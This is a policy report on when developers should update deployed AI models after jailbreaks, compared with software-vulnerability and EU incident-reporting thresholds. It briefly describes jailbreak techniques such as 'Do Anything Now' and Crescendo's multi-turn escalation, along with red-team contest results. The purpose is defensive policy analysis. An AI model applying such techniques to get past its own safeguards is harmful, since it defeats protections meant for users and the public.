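# Incident-count and severity thresholds for updating deployed AI models after adversarial use

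## What a trigger is and what counts as a model update

Developers sometimes change an AI model after release because people have deliberately obtained harmful help from it. A developer who learns of such a case has to decide how quickly and how strongly to respond. Many software security programmes make a similar decision by rule. They require someone to issue a fix by a certain date when exploitation of a flaw is confirmed (the basis of the KEV catalog kept by the US agency CISA), when a certain number of incidents occur within a period, or when a severity score exceeds a fixed value. Whether such rules also suit an AI model under deliberate attack is an open question, because most successful attacks on a model go unreported and attackers change their behaviour once a rule or a fix is in place.

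Suppose a developer has three reports about its model. A researcher writes that a certain wording makes the model produce working attack code. A screenshot on social media appears to show the same thing. The developer's monitoring has flagged an account whose conversations look like a third case. The developer can change the model immediately, include a fix in the next scheduled release, or leave the model unchanged. A hurried fix will probably block some customers with legitimate purposes, while waiting lets anyone else who finds the method use it.

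At present, developers mostly decide this for themselves. In the experience of FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for several large developers, the companies listen but dispute how serious a finding is, set the timetable for a fix on their own, and do not promise to act at all (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*).

### Attempts, bypasses and incidents

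A model's safeguards are the measures that stop it from giving harmful help. They include refusal training, which teaches the model to decline; safety classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests or outputs and block the harmful ones; and monitoring, access controls and account bans. An adversarial attempt is any deliberate effort to get past these safeguards, and a bypass is an attempt that succeeds.

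A jailbreak is the technique behind a bypass. Kumari's *Explained* cites Microsoft's definition of a jailbreak as a technique that causes an AI system's safeguards to fail, with consequences that depend on what those safeguards were there to prevent. Many people use "bypass" and "jailbreak" interchangeably, as Anthropic does in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), but the distinction matters when counting incidents because one jailbreak posted on a forum can lead to thousands of bypasses.

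Some jailbreaks unlock a single answer, while a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, gives the example of "Do Anything Now", a block of text that early ChatGPT users could add to almost any forbidden question to get an answer. Organisations have not agreed on how wide the range must be. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) reserves its gravest category for jailbreaks that extract detailed and accurate information on the majority of questions within a domain. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) sets the threshold at more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. A technique that draws full answers to 60% of the questions would therefore meet Anthropic's threshold but not FAR.AI's, so a rule triggered by "any universal jailbreak"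 would apply at one organisation and not at the other.

A public contest shows how much harder it can be to find a universal jailbreak than a single bypass. Anthropic invited people to attack an earlier set of classifiers with eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 participants who got past the classifiers on the first question, four got past them on all eight. Those four each needed an estimated 33 hours or more, and 50 on average. The answers also tended to contain less detail than an unguarded model gives, though Anthropic notes that participants moved on as soon as an answer passed and had no reason to improve it. The quality of the answers matters because it affects how much a jailbreak adds to what an attacker could already do with available tools, which security researchers call capability gain or uplift.

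An incident is a bypass, or a group of connected bypasses, that the developer has confirmed. Confirmation can be disputed. Shortly after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, one of its most capable models, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it, and the company replied that this was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

This report excludes two related problems because neither involves an adversary who studies the developer's response and looks for a way around it. First, a model can fail without being attacked. Meta, for example, withdrew its science model Galactica because it made things up. Second, an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with some independence, can exceed its authority without being prompted to. Both problems may still call for an urgent update.

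### The range of updates

A model update is any change to the deployed system that the developer makes in response to a trigger. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), a proposal for incident response at AI companies, lists twenty possible restrictions, from blocking one user to decommissioning the model. Most updates fall into six kinds.

The quickest response is to block a known prompt or the account that sent it. This requires no training, so an engineer can probably do it within hours, and other users will hardly notice. But it protects very little if the attacker can reword the prompt, and some techniques don't depend on a single prompt that could be blocked. In Crescendo, which Microsoft researchers described in 2024, the user begins with harmless questions and works towards the forbidden one. Kumari reports that fewer than ten exchanges could be enough.

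To retrain a classifier after a jailbreak is reported, Anthropic has a language model write many variations on the jailbreak and then trains the classifier on them. Building the new classifier takes 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it takes one to two hours, but getting it into production can add days. The company says it can often make such adjustments within one to ten days. It tested the method on about 16,000 prompts from earlier attacks, training on variations of the older half and measuring the result on the newer half. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 11% to 0.53%.

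*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) independently supports the speed of this kind of update. It describes a classifier that detects unfamiliar inputs and learns from them. In a test with ten jailbreak methods, the classifier reached a 100% block rate after a median of two update steps. LlamaGuard, a widely used classifier, needed twice as many under the same training. Both experiments used attacks that researchers had already collected, so they show that a classifier can quickly learn a technique it has seen but provide little evidence about attackers who probe the new version and adjust.

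Changing the refusal training is slower because the developer alters the model itself and has to check that it still does everything else well. Anthropic gives no separate figure for this. Its slower tier of response, which takes weeks to months, is for attacks that reveal a fundamental weakness and require new defences, and a new round of refusal training probably takes closer to that than to an afternoon. Google has argued that jailbreaks require long-term work across disciplines, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that some methods block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. Anthropic's figures support the objection where a classifier is enough, but Google's position is more plausible where the underlying model's behaviour has to change.

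*Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) tests a small trained prefix that changes a model's safety behaviour without retraining the whole model. The prefix protected against three known types of attack about as well as an improved version of the model did, and it needed little training. If the result holds for the largest commercial models, developers could make such changes much sooner, without waiting for the next release.

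Restricting access by verified identity keeps the capability available to people the developer has checked. How quickly a developer can do this depends almost entirely on preparation. It can cut off everyone else at once if it already has a list of vetted customers, but otherwise it has to build the checks during the emergency. When a US government order barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everybody.

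A developer can also route requests to a weaker model. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, Anthropic sends it to the less capable Opus 4.8, so that customers blocked by mistake still get an answer. *Deployment Corrections* describes a broader version, in which all users except those in safety-critical work return to the previous generation of model until the developer has fixed the vulnerability. Either switch should be quick if the routing already exists.

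Withdrawal is also fast, but it is the most disruptive option. Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within 16 hours of launch, and Meta pulled Galactica after three days. *Deployment Corrections* points out that neither system had been available long enough for customers to depend on it. Withdrawing a model that runs inside other companies' products can break those products, and in some industries it could endanger lives. The developer's fastest options are therefore the weakest one and the most drastic one, while more precise repairs take longer.

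### The parts of a trigger

A trigger is a rule that specifies an observation, the action it requires, who must take that action, and the deadline. The following table shows its six parts for an invented company.

| Part | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Quantity observed | Confirmed bypasses that produced working attack code, at most one per account |
| Time window | Any seven days in a row |
| Threshold | Three |
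| Deadline | 72 hours after the third confirmation |
| Action | Retrain the classifier on the technique and deploy it |
| Decision-maker | The head of safeguards, or the deputy on call |

Under this rule, Monday's reports count as one confirmed bypass, so the trigger does not fire. An analyst finds that the screenshot came from the researcher who had also written in, so those two reports describe the same bypass. The flagged account had obtained only a textbook explanation. If the company had chosen to count reports instead, the trigger would have fired. With a thirty-day window, two cases from earlier in the month might have brought the total to three.

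Published rules tend to leave some of these parts open. *Deployment Corrections* gives an example about biological weapons. The threshold is demonstrable evidence that someone has used the model to design a dangerous new pathogen, or has used similar capabilities to design a harmless agent. The action is an emergency meeting and a decision to move most users back to the older model. One event is enough, so the rule needs no time window, but the example has no deadline. Anthropic's 2025 report sets a deadline. The Responsible Scaling Officer must investigate and take corrective action within 30 days of the company learning of a change that could materially weaken its safety case. However, the report does not quantify "materially", and it leaves the choice of action to the officer.

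The decision to act can be automated. *Deployment Corrections* recommends automatic action where a human would be too slow, such as a filter that stops the text of a pathogen design before it reaches the user. It recommends human judgement where the situation calls for deliberation or no one foresaw it. A company can also give many people the authority to act. Any worker on Toyota's production line could pull a cord to stop it, and Amazon has given its customer-service agents a similar power to take a product off sale.

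### False alarms and delay

The threshold is the hardest number to choose. A lower threshold causes more false alarms, in which the trigger fires although the underlying danger has not risen. Suppose the invented company opens a reward programme for researchers, and three of them submit valid bypasses in the same week. The count reaches three because more people are looking, though the danger from criminals may be the same as before. Each false alarm takes staff time, and the resulting update may harm legitimate users.

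That harm is measurable. When Anthropic retrained its classifier in the experiment above, the share of harmless questions that it wrongly blocked rose from 17.9% to 21.5% on a set of advanced biology questions, or about 36 more in every thousand. Fortress, a benchmark from the data company Scale AI, pairs each adversarial prompt with a benign one for this reason: Scale AI's *Fortress* scores a model both on the harmful help it gives and on the harmless requests it refuses. (Such a refusal is a classifier's or a model's mistake about one request. A false alarm, as the term applies to triggers, is a mistaken decision to update the whole system.)

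A high threshold avoids most of this but causes detection delay, the time between a rise in danger and the trigger firing. If a jailbreak spreads through a closed forum and the third confirmed case turns up after five weeks, everyone in the forum has had five weeks to use it.

How much delay a developer can accept depends on how long the misuse takes. Anthropic expects that a person without expert training trying to build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so a fix within ten days would interrupt the project. It acknowledges that someone might instead get a usable plan in a short session and carry it out without the model. Ten days is also a long time to leave open a jailbreak that yields a working cyberattack in one conversation. The evidence needed depends on how drastic the action is. A company can block an account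 on thin evidence but should want much more before it withdraws a model, so a single threshold for all six kinds of update would make little sense.

### Where a model differs from ordinary software

A software patch usually fixes a specific defect by correcting the faulty lines of code, and the same attack then fails on every patched machine. A language model has no such lines to correct. Its refusals and its classifiers' decisions depend on a boundary between acceptable and unacceptable requests, learned from examples during training, and an update shifts that boundary. CNAS explains that better training data can sharpen the boundary, but no model generalises perfectly, so there is always some way past it. After Anthropic's experimental retraining, roughly one attack in 190 still succeeded, and an attacker can try repeatedly.

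Shifting a boundary can stop attacks that nobody has reported yet, which a patch for one software defect rarely does. Anthropic has found that training against one category of jailbreak can also protect against entirely new ones. But shifting a boundary can also block harmless requests that used to go through, so developers sometimes move it back. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* describes an update after which the classifier blocks far fewer benign questions about biology than it did at launch.

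Harmful use of a model can also look the same as legitimate use. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups, from prohibited uses such as ransomware to benign ones such as debugging. The groups in between include activities such as writing exploits and testing a network by breaking into it, which both criminals and hired security testers do. Whether these activities are harmful depends on who is asking and whose permission they have, and the text of a request seldom shows either.

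This ambiguity affects the incident count. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, a buffer it calls a safety margin. A jailbreak that gets through only requests in this buffer bypasses the classifier but gives the attacker almost nothing, and Anthropic classes it as minor. If the invented company counted every request that slipped past its classifier, three students who got help with ordinary debugging would trigger the same emergency update as three criminals who got working attack code.

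## Confirmed exploitation as a trigger in software security

Software security teams have long faced more flaws than they can treat as emergencies. Each publicly known flaw, or vulnerability, receives an identifier called a CVE ID, after the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures programme. CISA's *BOD 22-01*, a binding operational directive that federal civilian agencies must follow, put the number in the US vulnerability database at more than 160,000 in 2021. An earlier directive had told those agencies to prioritise fixes by severity score. CISA has since moved them towards prioritising by evidence that attackers are using a flaw, because severity scores were a poor guide to what attackers do.

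### What severity scores miss

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates each flaw from 0 to 10. Scores from 7 to 8.9 count as "high" and scores of 9 or more as "critical". The base score depends on characteristics of the flaw itself, such as whether an attacker can reach it over a network, how complicated the attack is, and how much damage it would do. It does not take into account whether anyone is exploiting the flaw.

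In 2019, CISA's *BOD 19-02* made the severity score a trigger for required fixes. When CISA's scans found a flaw on an internet-accessible federal system, the responsible agency had 15 calendar days from first detection to fix it if it was critical, or 30 if it was high-severity.

Two years later, CISA explained why it no longer relied on the score alone. Attackers had publicly exploited less than 4% of all listed flaws. Many critical flaws are so complex, or need such special conditions, that researchers have demonstrated them only in laboratories. Attackers also combine flaws, using a low-scoring one to get a foothold and another to gain more control, so a medium score doesn't guarantee safety.

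Research on a rival score, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), shows how much work the severity rule wasted. EPSS is a machine-learning model that estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) lists the flaw's age, the vendor, online mentions and published attack code among its inputs. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) also lists attacks observed by sensors and by honeypots, which are decoy systems meant to attract attackers. The model recalculates its scores daily as this information changes.

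A prioritization rule's coverage is the share of exploited flaws it selects for fixing, and its efficiency is the share of selected flaws that attackers exploit. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023) found that fixing every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or more achieved 82.1% coverage but required fixing 58.1% of all published flaws. The third version of EPSS achieved about the same coverage with 7.3%, or just under 14,000 flaws. Those figures imply that the CVSS rule would have required fixing roughly 110,000.

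Raising the CVSS threshold doesn't solve the problem. At 9.1 and above, coverage (the share of exploited flaws that get fixed) fell to 33.5%, and efficiency (the share of fixes that go to flaws with recorded attacks) was 6.1%. An EPSS strategy in the same paper reached 90.4% coverage and 24.1% efficiency. The original *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019) found the same pattern in a smaller dataset. Fixing only flaws with the maximum CVSS score took 432 fixes and achieved 14.9% coverage, while EPSS reached the same coverage with 61 fixes.

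People who helped build EPSS made both comparisons, and both depend on the attacks that their data sources happened to record. *FORGE* (2026) objects that neither score has been validated against actual exploitation attempts. For example, EPSS treats the existence of attack code as a warning sign without checking that the code works. *Ties at the Top* (2026) proposes a stricter comparison, in which an analyst can examine only a fixed number of flaws and knows only the scores available that day. CVSS has at most 101 possible values, so many flaws can tie at the cutoff, and the analyst can't use the score to choose among them.

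These objections make the exact percentages less reliable, but the gap is large enough that CVSS alone is hard to defend as an emergency trigger. EPSS also has a drawback as the basis for a compulsory order. It is a forecast, and FIRST, the security association that maintains it, does not publish the underlying data or the model, so an agency told to interrupt its services over a score of 0.09 could not check how the score was calculated. An order based on a documented attack is easier to explain and to dispute.

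### The KEV catalog and a threshold of one

CISA set up its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog in 2021. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* gives three conditions for an entry. The flaw must have a CVE ID, reliable evidence must show that someone has actively exploited it "in the wild", and there must be a clear action that affected organisations can take, such as installing the vendor's update. The conditions were the same in May 2026, when CISA opened a web form for nominating flaws, as Chemical Facility Security News' *CISA Announces KEV Nominations* (2026) reported.

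Here, "exploited" means that an attacker ran code on a real system without the owner's permission and meant the attack to succeed. An attack counts even if it fails because the target was not vulnerable or was a honeypot. Security research and scanning the internet for vulnerable machines do not count. A proof of concept, which is code written to show that an attack is possible, does not count either, even if its author has published it for anyone to use.

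The KEV catalog's criteria contain no minimum number of attacks, so in the terms of the previous section, it has a count threshold of one and no time window. CISA will list a flaw that is many years old if reliable evidence of exploitation turns up, and a listing does not mean that attacks are going on now. CISA removes an entry only if the vendor's update causes more trouble than the flaw, and restores it when the vendor has fixed the update.

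A threshold this low would normally produce many false alarms, which CISA limits by requiring good evidence. When a security company or researcher reports an attack, CISA meets with them to discuss the evidence. It accepts a vendor's own advisory as accurate, but it traces news stories and other companies' press releases back to their original sources. If it still has doubts, it makes an internal note and leaves the flaw out of the catalog until better evidence appears. Once the evidence is good enough, CISA updates the catalog within 24 hours.

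One confirmed case of exploitation can be enough to trigger a response because copies of the same software share the same flaw. An attack on one organisation shows that somebody has a working method and is willing to use it, and that method will probably work on other unpatched copies. More cases would help establish how widespread the attacks are, but would add little evidence about whether the flaw is dangerous.

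Under BOD 22-01, agencies generally had two weeks to fix a flaw after it entered the catalog, or six months if its CVE ID was assigned before 2021. CISA could set a different deadline for grave risks. If no update was available, agencies had to take the product off their networks. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counted 324 additions to the catalog in 2026 up to 27 November, up from 224 in 2025. Some of that growth may reflect better reporting rather than more attacks. The catalog also has gaps, which a later section discusses.

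### The 2026 directive

On 10 June 2026 CISA replaced the severity rule of 2019 and the KEV rule of 2021 with a single directive. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) gives as one reason that attackers' use of AI may shorten the time between the release of a patch and the first attack. The deadline for fixing a flaw now depends on the answers to four questions:

- Is the affected system publicly exposed? It is if outsiders without a login can reach it over a public network such as the internet.
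- Is the flaw in the KEV catalog?
- Can an attacker automate the attack? The answer is yes if software can reliably carry out every stage from finding a target to exploiting it.
- Does the attack give partial or total control? Total control includes obtaining all the information on the system.

The questions and deadlines closely follow Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, or SSVC, a method from Carnegie Mellon University that leads to a decision about what to do rather than a score. CERT/CC's *HOW TO USE THE CISA RESPONSE TIMELINE SSVC DECISION TREE*, from the university's security coordination centre, sets out all sixteen combinations of answers in the directive:

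| In KEV? | Publicly exposed? | Automatable? | Deadline if control is partial | Deadline if control is total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Next system upgrade | Next system upgrade |
| No | No | Yes | 60 days | 60 days |
| No | Yes | No | 60 days | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Yes | 14 days | 3 days |
| Yes | No | No | 14 days | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Yes | 14 days | 3 days and forensic check |
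| Yes | Yes | No | 14 days | 3 days and forensic check |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 days | 3 days and forensic check |

"Next system upgrade" means the next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild. The other deadlines are counted in calendar days, so the fix for a flaw listed on a Friday can be due on Monday, as IANS Research's *Prep for CISA's New Patch Requirements and Timelines* (2026) warns.

A flaw that meets any three of the four criteria has a three-day deadline, as Federal News Network's *AI directive focuses patching efforts on ‘highest risk’ vulnerabilities* (2026) correctly reports. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* and ExecutiveGov's *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk* mention this deadline only in an example where a flaw meets all four. Because three are enough, the deadline can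 apply before anyone has confirmed an attack, if the system is exposed, the attack is automatable and the attacker would gain total control. Confirmed exploitation is still the strongest single factor, since a KEV listing alone shortens the deadline to 14 days, but CISA no longer waits for it in the worst cases.

The forensic check applies when a flaw is in the KEV catalog, gives total control, and is either exposed or automatable. The agency must then find out whether an attacker has already broken in, because patching the flaw does not remove an existing intruder. According to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, CISA recommends that agencies identify the affected systems within two hours of the KEV listing. On the first day, agencies should collect evidence before installing the patch, because data in a computer's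 memory disappears when the machine is switched off. They should also begin containing the affected systems that day, spend the second day looking for signs of unauthorised access, and produce a report by the end of the third.

The new directive is stricter than the old rules for a few flaws and more lenient for many. A critical flaw on an exposed system used to have a 15-day deadline regardless of how attackers could use it, and can now have a deadline of 3, 14 or 60 days. A recent KEV entry used to have 14 days by default and now has either 3 or 14. CISA tested the new system on the flaws at one large agency and found that 1% would have the three-day deadline, while about 60% could wait for the next upgrade. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, told Federal News Network that CISA chose three days over 24 hours because it thought agencies could meet the three-day deadline.

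Others doubt that agencies can meet the deadlines. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV catalog at CISA, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and wrote on LinkedIn that he was "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies could keep to them. Mondaq's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management*, a lawyers' briefing, calls the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic". The trial at a single unnamed agency is weak evidence against these doubts. The deadlines apply from 7 December 2026, so there is no record yet of how well agencies meet them.

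CISA publishes answers to three of the questions and leaves the agency to determine whether its own system is exposed. But Garrity reports in *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA’s Accelerated Remediation Timelines* that only 45.8% of CVEs have the data needed to judge automation and control. His company, VulnCheck, sells that data, so it has an interest in pointing out the gap. FedRAMP, which certifies cloud services for US government use, has dealt with part of the problem. Under rules it described after the directive came out, cloud providers must assume that attackers can automate an exploit unless they have evidence to the contrary (FedRAMP, 2026).

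### One flaw as its status changes

Suppose a vendor announces a flaw in its file-transfer software and publishes a patch. Exploiting the flaw gives an attacker total control, but each attack needs manual preparation, and nobody has reported one. A federal agency runs two copies of the software, one that staff use on the internal network and one that outside contractors reach over the internet.

On the first day, the exposed copy has a 14-day deadline, while the internal copy can wait for its next major upgrade, which might be a year away.

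A week later someone publishes a tool that automates the whole attack. The deadline falls to three days for the exposed copy and 60 days for the internal copy, even though there is still no confirmed attack.

Then a hospital finds that criminals have used the flaw to get into its server, and CISA adds the flaw to the catalog. The exposed copy keeps its three-day deadline, but the agency must now also carry out a forensic check. The deadline for the internal copy drops from 60 days to three, and that copy needs a forensic check too. Confirmation makes the most difference when the other three answers had not already made the case urgent.

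The agency can sometimes change the deadline without installing anything, because deadlines depend on current facts. If it had disconnected the exposed copy from the internet after the tool appeared but before the KEV listing, the deadline would have gone from three days to 60. After the listing, disconnecting it would not change the deadline, because the flaw would still be in the catalog, automatable and capable of giving total control. The CVSS base score would have stayed the same throughout.

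### Reporting duties and emergency releases

The KEV catalog and BOD 26-04 govern organisations that use software, but the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has applied a similar trigger to manufacturers since 11 September 2026. When a manufacturer learns that a flaw in one of its products is being actively exploited, it must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. It must send a final report no later than 14 days after a fix or other protective measure becomes available. The reports go through a shared platform to the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and to a national response team. The manufacturer must also tell affected users.

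The threshold is again one confirmed case, but it triggers a report rather than a repair. The time limits for the early warning and the fuller notification start when the manufacturer becomes aware of the exploitation, so they may start late if it does not look for attacks. The time limit for the final report starts only when a fix or other measure exists. A manufacturer that takes three months to write a patch could therefore comply with all three, although the Act's wider requirement to deal with vulnerabilities without delay will apply from December 2027.

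Vendors decide for themselves when to issue a fix outside their normal schedule. Microsoft normally publishes security updates on the second Tuesday of each month, and issues "out-of-band" updates for problems too urgent to wait. Its scheduled release in July 2025 included fixes for two flaws in SharePoint, a document-sharing program used by organisations. Attackers found a way around those fixes and were breaking into servers by 18 July. Microsoft began issuing emergency updates on 20 July, about three weeks before its next scheduled release. On the same day, CISA added the new flaw to the KEV catalog and gave agencies one day to act.

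In that case, confirmed exploitation started the emergency process within days. The first patch had not fully closed the hole, so software fixes, like fixes to AI models, can be incomplete. But Microsoft could examine the code, find what the patch had missed and correct it.

### Whether the trigger fires in time

A rule triggered by confirmed exploitation cannot protect the first victim, unless the first target is a honeypot. Its value depends on how many other organisations fix the flaw before attackers reach them, which in turn depends on how quickly exploitation follows disclosure.

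In 2021, when CISA created the catalog, it reported that attackers had used 42% of known exploited flaws on the day of disclosure, half within two days and 75% within 28 days. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, found that the average time between a patch's release and exploitation fell from 63 days for flaws exploited in 2018 and 2019 to 32 days for 2021 and 2022, and to five days for 2023. VulnCheck reported that attacks began on or before the day the CVE became public for about 29% of the flaws with first evidence of exploitation in 2025, up from about 24% in 2024.

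The figures are not directly comparable, because Mandiant measures from the patch, VulnCheck measures from publication of the CVE, and an average can hide a few very slow cases. Both still show that a large minority of exploited flaws are attacked before most defenders have had any chance to respond. A deadline that starts at disclosure, however short, would not help with those flaws.

Waiting for confirmation also adds delay. CISA lists a flaw within 24 hours of having evidence of exploitation, but that evidence may arrive late. Garrity claims that VulnCheck often has such evidence days, months or even years before a flaw enters the KEV catalog. This is again a vendor describing its own product, but some lag is likely because CISA doesn't list doubtful cases. Help Net Security's *CISA orders federal agencies to "patch smarter"* (2026) describes a partial remedy proposed by NIST, the US standards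 agency. The proposed measure, Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities, estimates the probability that attackers have already used a flaw, even if nobody has reported it.

Organisations are then slow to fix the listed flaws. CISA officials quoted by CyberScoop cite Verizon's finding that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of KEV-listed flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a full fix was 43 days. Not all of those organisations were federal agencies, and many had no legal duty to follow the catalog. Still, at that pace, issuing the alert a week earlier would make a limited difference.

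Confirmed exploitation comes too late as a trigger to protect the first victims, but often early enough to protect everyone else who acts on it. This explains why BOD 26-04 gives a three-day deadline to some flaws that nobody is known to have exploited. When a flaw is exposed, automatable and capable of giving total control, attacks on thousands of machines could follow the first within hours, possibly leaving no useful time between confirmation and mass exploitation. For a flaw that takes manual work at each target, that interval is probably longer and waiting for evidence is less risky.

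### What carries over to AI models

A KEV entry depends on a shared identifier, a reproducible flaw, and an available fix. A jailbreak meets each of these conditions only partly, if at all.

Some jailbreaks have names, such as Do Anything Now or Crescendo, but these refer to families of prompts rather than single defects, and no registry comparable to the CVE programme is in general use for jailbreaks. Analysts looking at two differently worded prompts have to judge whether they are seeing one jailbreak or two, whereas administrators can usually tell whether their servers share a flaw by comparing version numbers. The analysts could count the prompts as one jailbreak if the same retrained classifier blocks both, but they would know that only after the update.

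Reproducing a jailbreak is possible but less certain than reproducing a software flaw. A model's answers can vary between attempts, so a prompt that worked once may fail later even if the system hasn't changed. The developer may also have adjusted a classifier in between. If the developer has kept the conversation and the exact version of the model and its safeguards, it can run the prompt a few hundred times and measure how often it works. CERT/CC already makes a small allowance for chance in software by counting an exploit as partial if it has only a low probability of giving total control. Tests of a jailbreak would normally produce a probability of this kind.

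CISA's third condition, that affected organisations have a clear action to take, is the closest match for AI models. It would be met because a developer can block an account, retrain a classifier or withdraw the model. These measures reduce a technique's success but may not end it, as Anthropic's retraining experiment showed.

A company that runs its AI model on its own servers can update it for every user at once, without waiting for thousands of organisations to install a patch, so much of the 43-day delay would disappear. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lack this advantage because they cannot make people replace their copies.

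CISA's standard of evidence would also work badly if a developer copied it unchanged. The KEV criteria exclude security research, so the invented company from the previous section could ignore two of its three reports: the researcher's working attack code and the screenshot of it. The third report, about a flagged account that got only a textbook explanation, is the least dangerous, but the company would have to act on it if the account's owner was really trying to misuse the model, because CISA counts failed attempts.

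A threshold of one confirmed attack suits software because such attacks are relatively rare and each is good evidence that other copies are vulnerable. However, people constantly try to bypass the safeguards of popular AI models, and some succeed. One bypass confirms only that the safeguards are imperfect, which the developer already knew. If each bypass required an emergency update, the developer would have to issue updates almost continuously.

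The structure of BOD 26-04 is more useful to a developer than the KEV catalog alone. Public exposure corresponds to whether anyone can use the model or only vetted customers. Automation corresponds to whether a script can apply the jailbreak to many requests or each bypass takes hours of skilled work. A developer could use these two criteria to set a short deadline before seeing any criminal use. Partial or total control has no direct counterpart, because a jailbreak normally gives the attacker answers rather than control of a machine. A developer would have to replace it with a measure of how much harm those answers make possible, which severity scales for jailbreaks try to provide.

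## Counts and rates as triggers

If a single incident triggered an update, a developer would be updating its model almost continuously, so the obvious remedy is a higher threshold. EU regulators and card networks already require companies to act once an incident affects a certain number or share of their customers, or once a certain number or share of their payments go wrong.

### Thresholds in EU incident law

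NIS2, the EU's general cybersecurity directive, requires companies to notify the authorities of "significant" incidents. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) defines "significant" for cloud services, data centres, online marketplaces, search engines, social networks and several other digital businesses. An incident is significant if it meets any one of the listed criteria, such as a direct financial loss, actual or possible, of more than €500,000 or 5% of the previous year's turnover, whichever is lower.

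Other criteria depend on the service. A cloud provider must report an outage that makes its service completely unavailable for more than 30 minutes. It must also report limited availability that lasts more than an hour and affects more than 5% of its EU users or more than one million of them, whichever number is smaller. The one-million limit therefore applies only to providers with more than 20 million EU users.

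A separate clause covers small incidents that recur. They count together as one significant incident if they have happened at least twice within six months, have the same apparent root cause, and jointly exceed the limit for financial loss. For example, a cloud provider with a turnover of €50 million might have two 20-minute outages, three months apart, because of the same faulty component, each costing €300,000. Neither is significant alone, but their combined cost of €600,000 exceeds the limit, so the provider must report them.

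Banks, insurers and other financial companies have their own law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), under which they report "major" incidents. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) sets the test. The incident must first have affected critical services. It is then major if someone has gained malicious access that may lead to data losses, or if it meets at least two of these thresholds:

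- It affects more than 10% of the clients using the service, or more than 100,000 clients. (Similar limits apply to trading partners and transactions.)
- It lasts more than 24 hours, or takes a critical service down for more than two hours.
- It costs more than €100,000.
- It affects two or more EU countries.
- It harms the company's reputation, for which a report in the media is enough.
- It damages or exposes data in a way that hurts the company's business or its compliance with the law.

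A failure of a critical service that costs €120,000 is therefore major if it lasts three hours, but not if it lasts 90 minutes and meets no other threshold. DORA has the same six-month clause on recurring incidents, and most companies must check every month whether it applies. The Commission reasons that repeated small failures with the same cause can point to a serious weakness in how the company manages risk.

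The Commission says it uses percentages so that the threshold adapts to a company's size and small firms do not carry an excessive reporting burden. It also uses fixed numbers because an incident at a very large bank can affect many people and still stay below 10%. If 200,000 of a bank's five million clients lose access, that is only 4%, but the incident still counts because it exceeds the fixed limit of 100,000.

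Companies often have to decide before they know exactly how many users an incident affected. Under NIS2, a company that cannot calculate this number must use its estimate of the possible maximum. Under DORA, it estimates the number from comparable periods. If an AI developer finds that 40 accounts have sent a known jailbreak and analysts have confirmed harmful answers in ten cases, the NIS2 approach gives a count of 40, while counting only confirmed bypasses gives ten.

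In the first results under DORA, financial companies reported 3,383 major incidents in 2025, or 0.18 per company, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESAs issue first report on DORA major ICT-related incidents* (2026). At that rate, an average company would file a report about once every five and a half years, so the thresholds select a small number of events. It is harder to judge whether they select the right ones, and the European Supervisory Authorities' *ESAs 2025 report on major ICT related incidents* (2026) still calls for much better and more comparable data. The rules may also change, since the Council of the EU announced a position in October on simplifying cyber reporting (*Digital rulebook*, 2026).

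Only 10% of the incidents reported under DORA related to cybersecurity, according to *ESAs publish the first report on DORA major ICT-related incidents*, an announcement from ESMA, the EU's securities regulator. DORA's record therefore consists mostly of breakdowns and errors, which do not adapt to a threshold as an attacker might. Both laws also require a report rather than a repair, so a badly placed threshold does less harm than it would if each crossing forced a company to change its product.

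The clause on recurring incidents is the easiest part for an AI developer to adopt. One jailbreak can produce many small bypasses, none serious enough to be treated as an emergency, and under this clause the developer would count them together. Its analysts would still have to decide which prompts belong to the same jailbreak.

### Visa's minimum count and minimum ratio

Visa's rule goes further than a report, because a business that exceeds the limits must take measures to reduce its risk. The Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program covers merchants and the acquirers, the banks that process card payments for them. Every month, Visa (2025) calculates a ratio for payments made without the physical card, such as online purchases:

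ratio = (fraud reports + disputes) ÷ settled transactions

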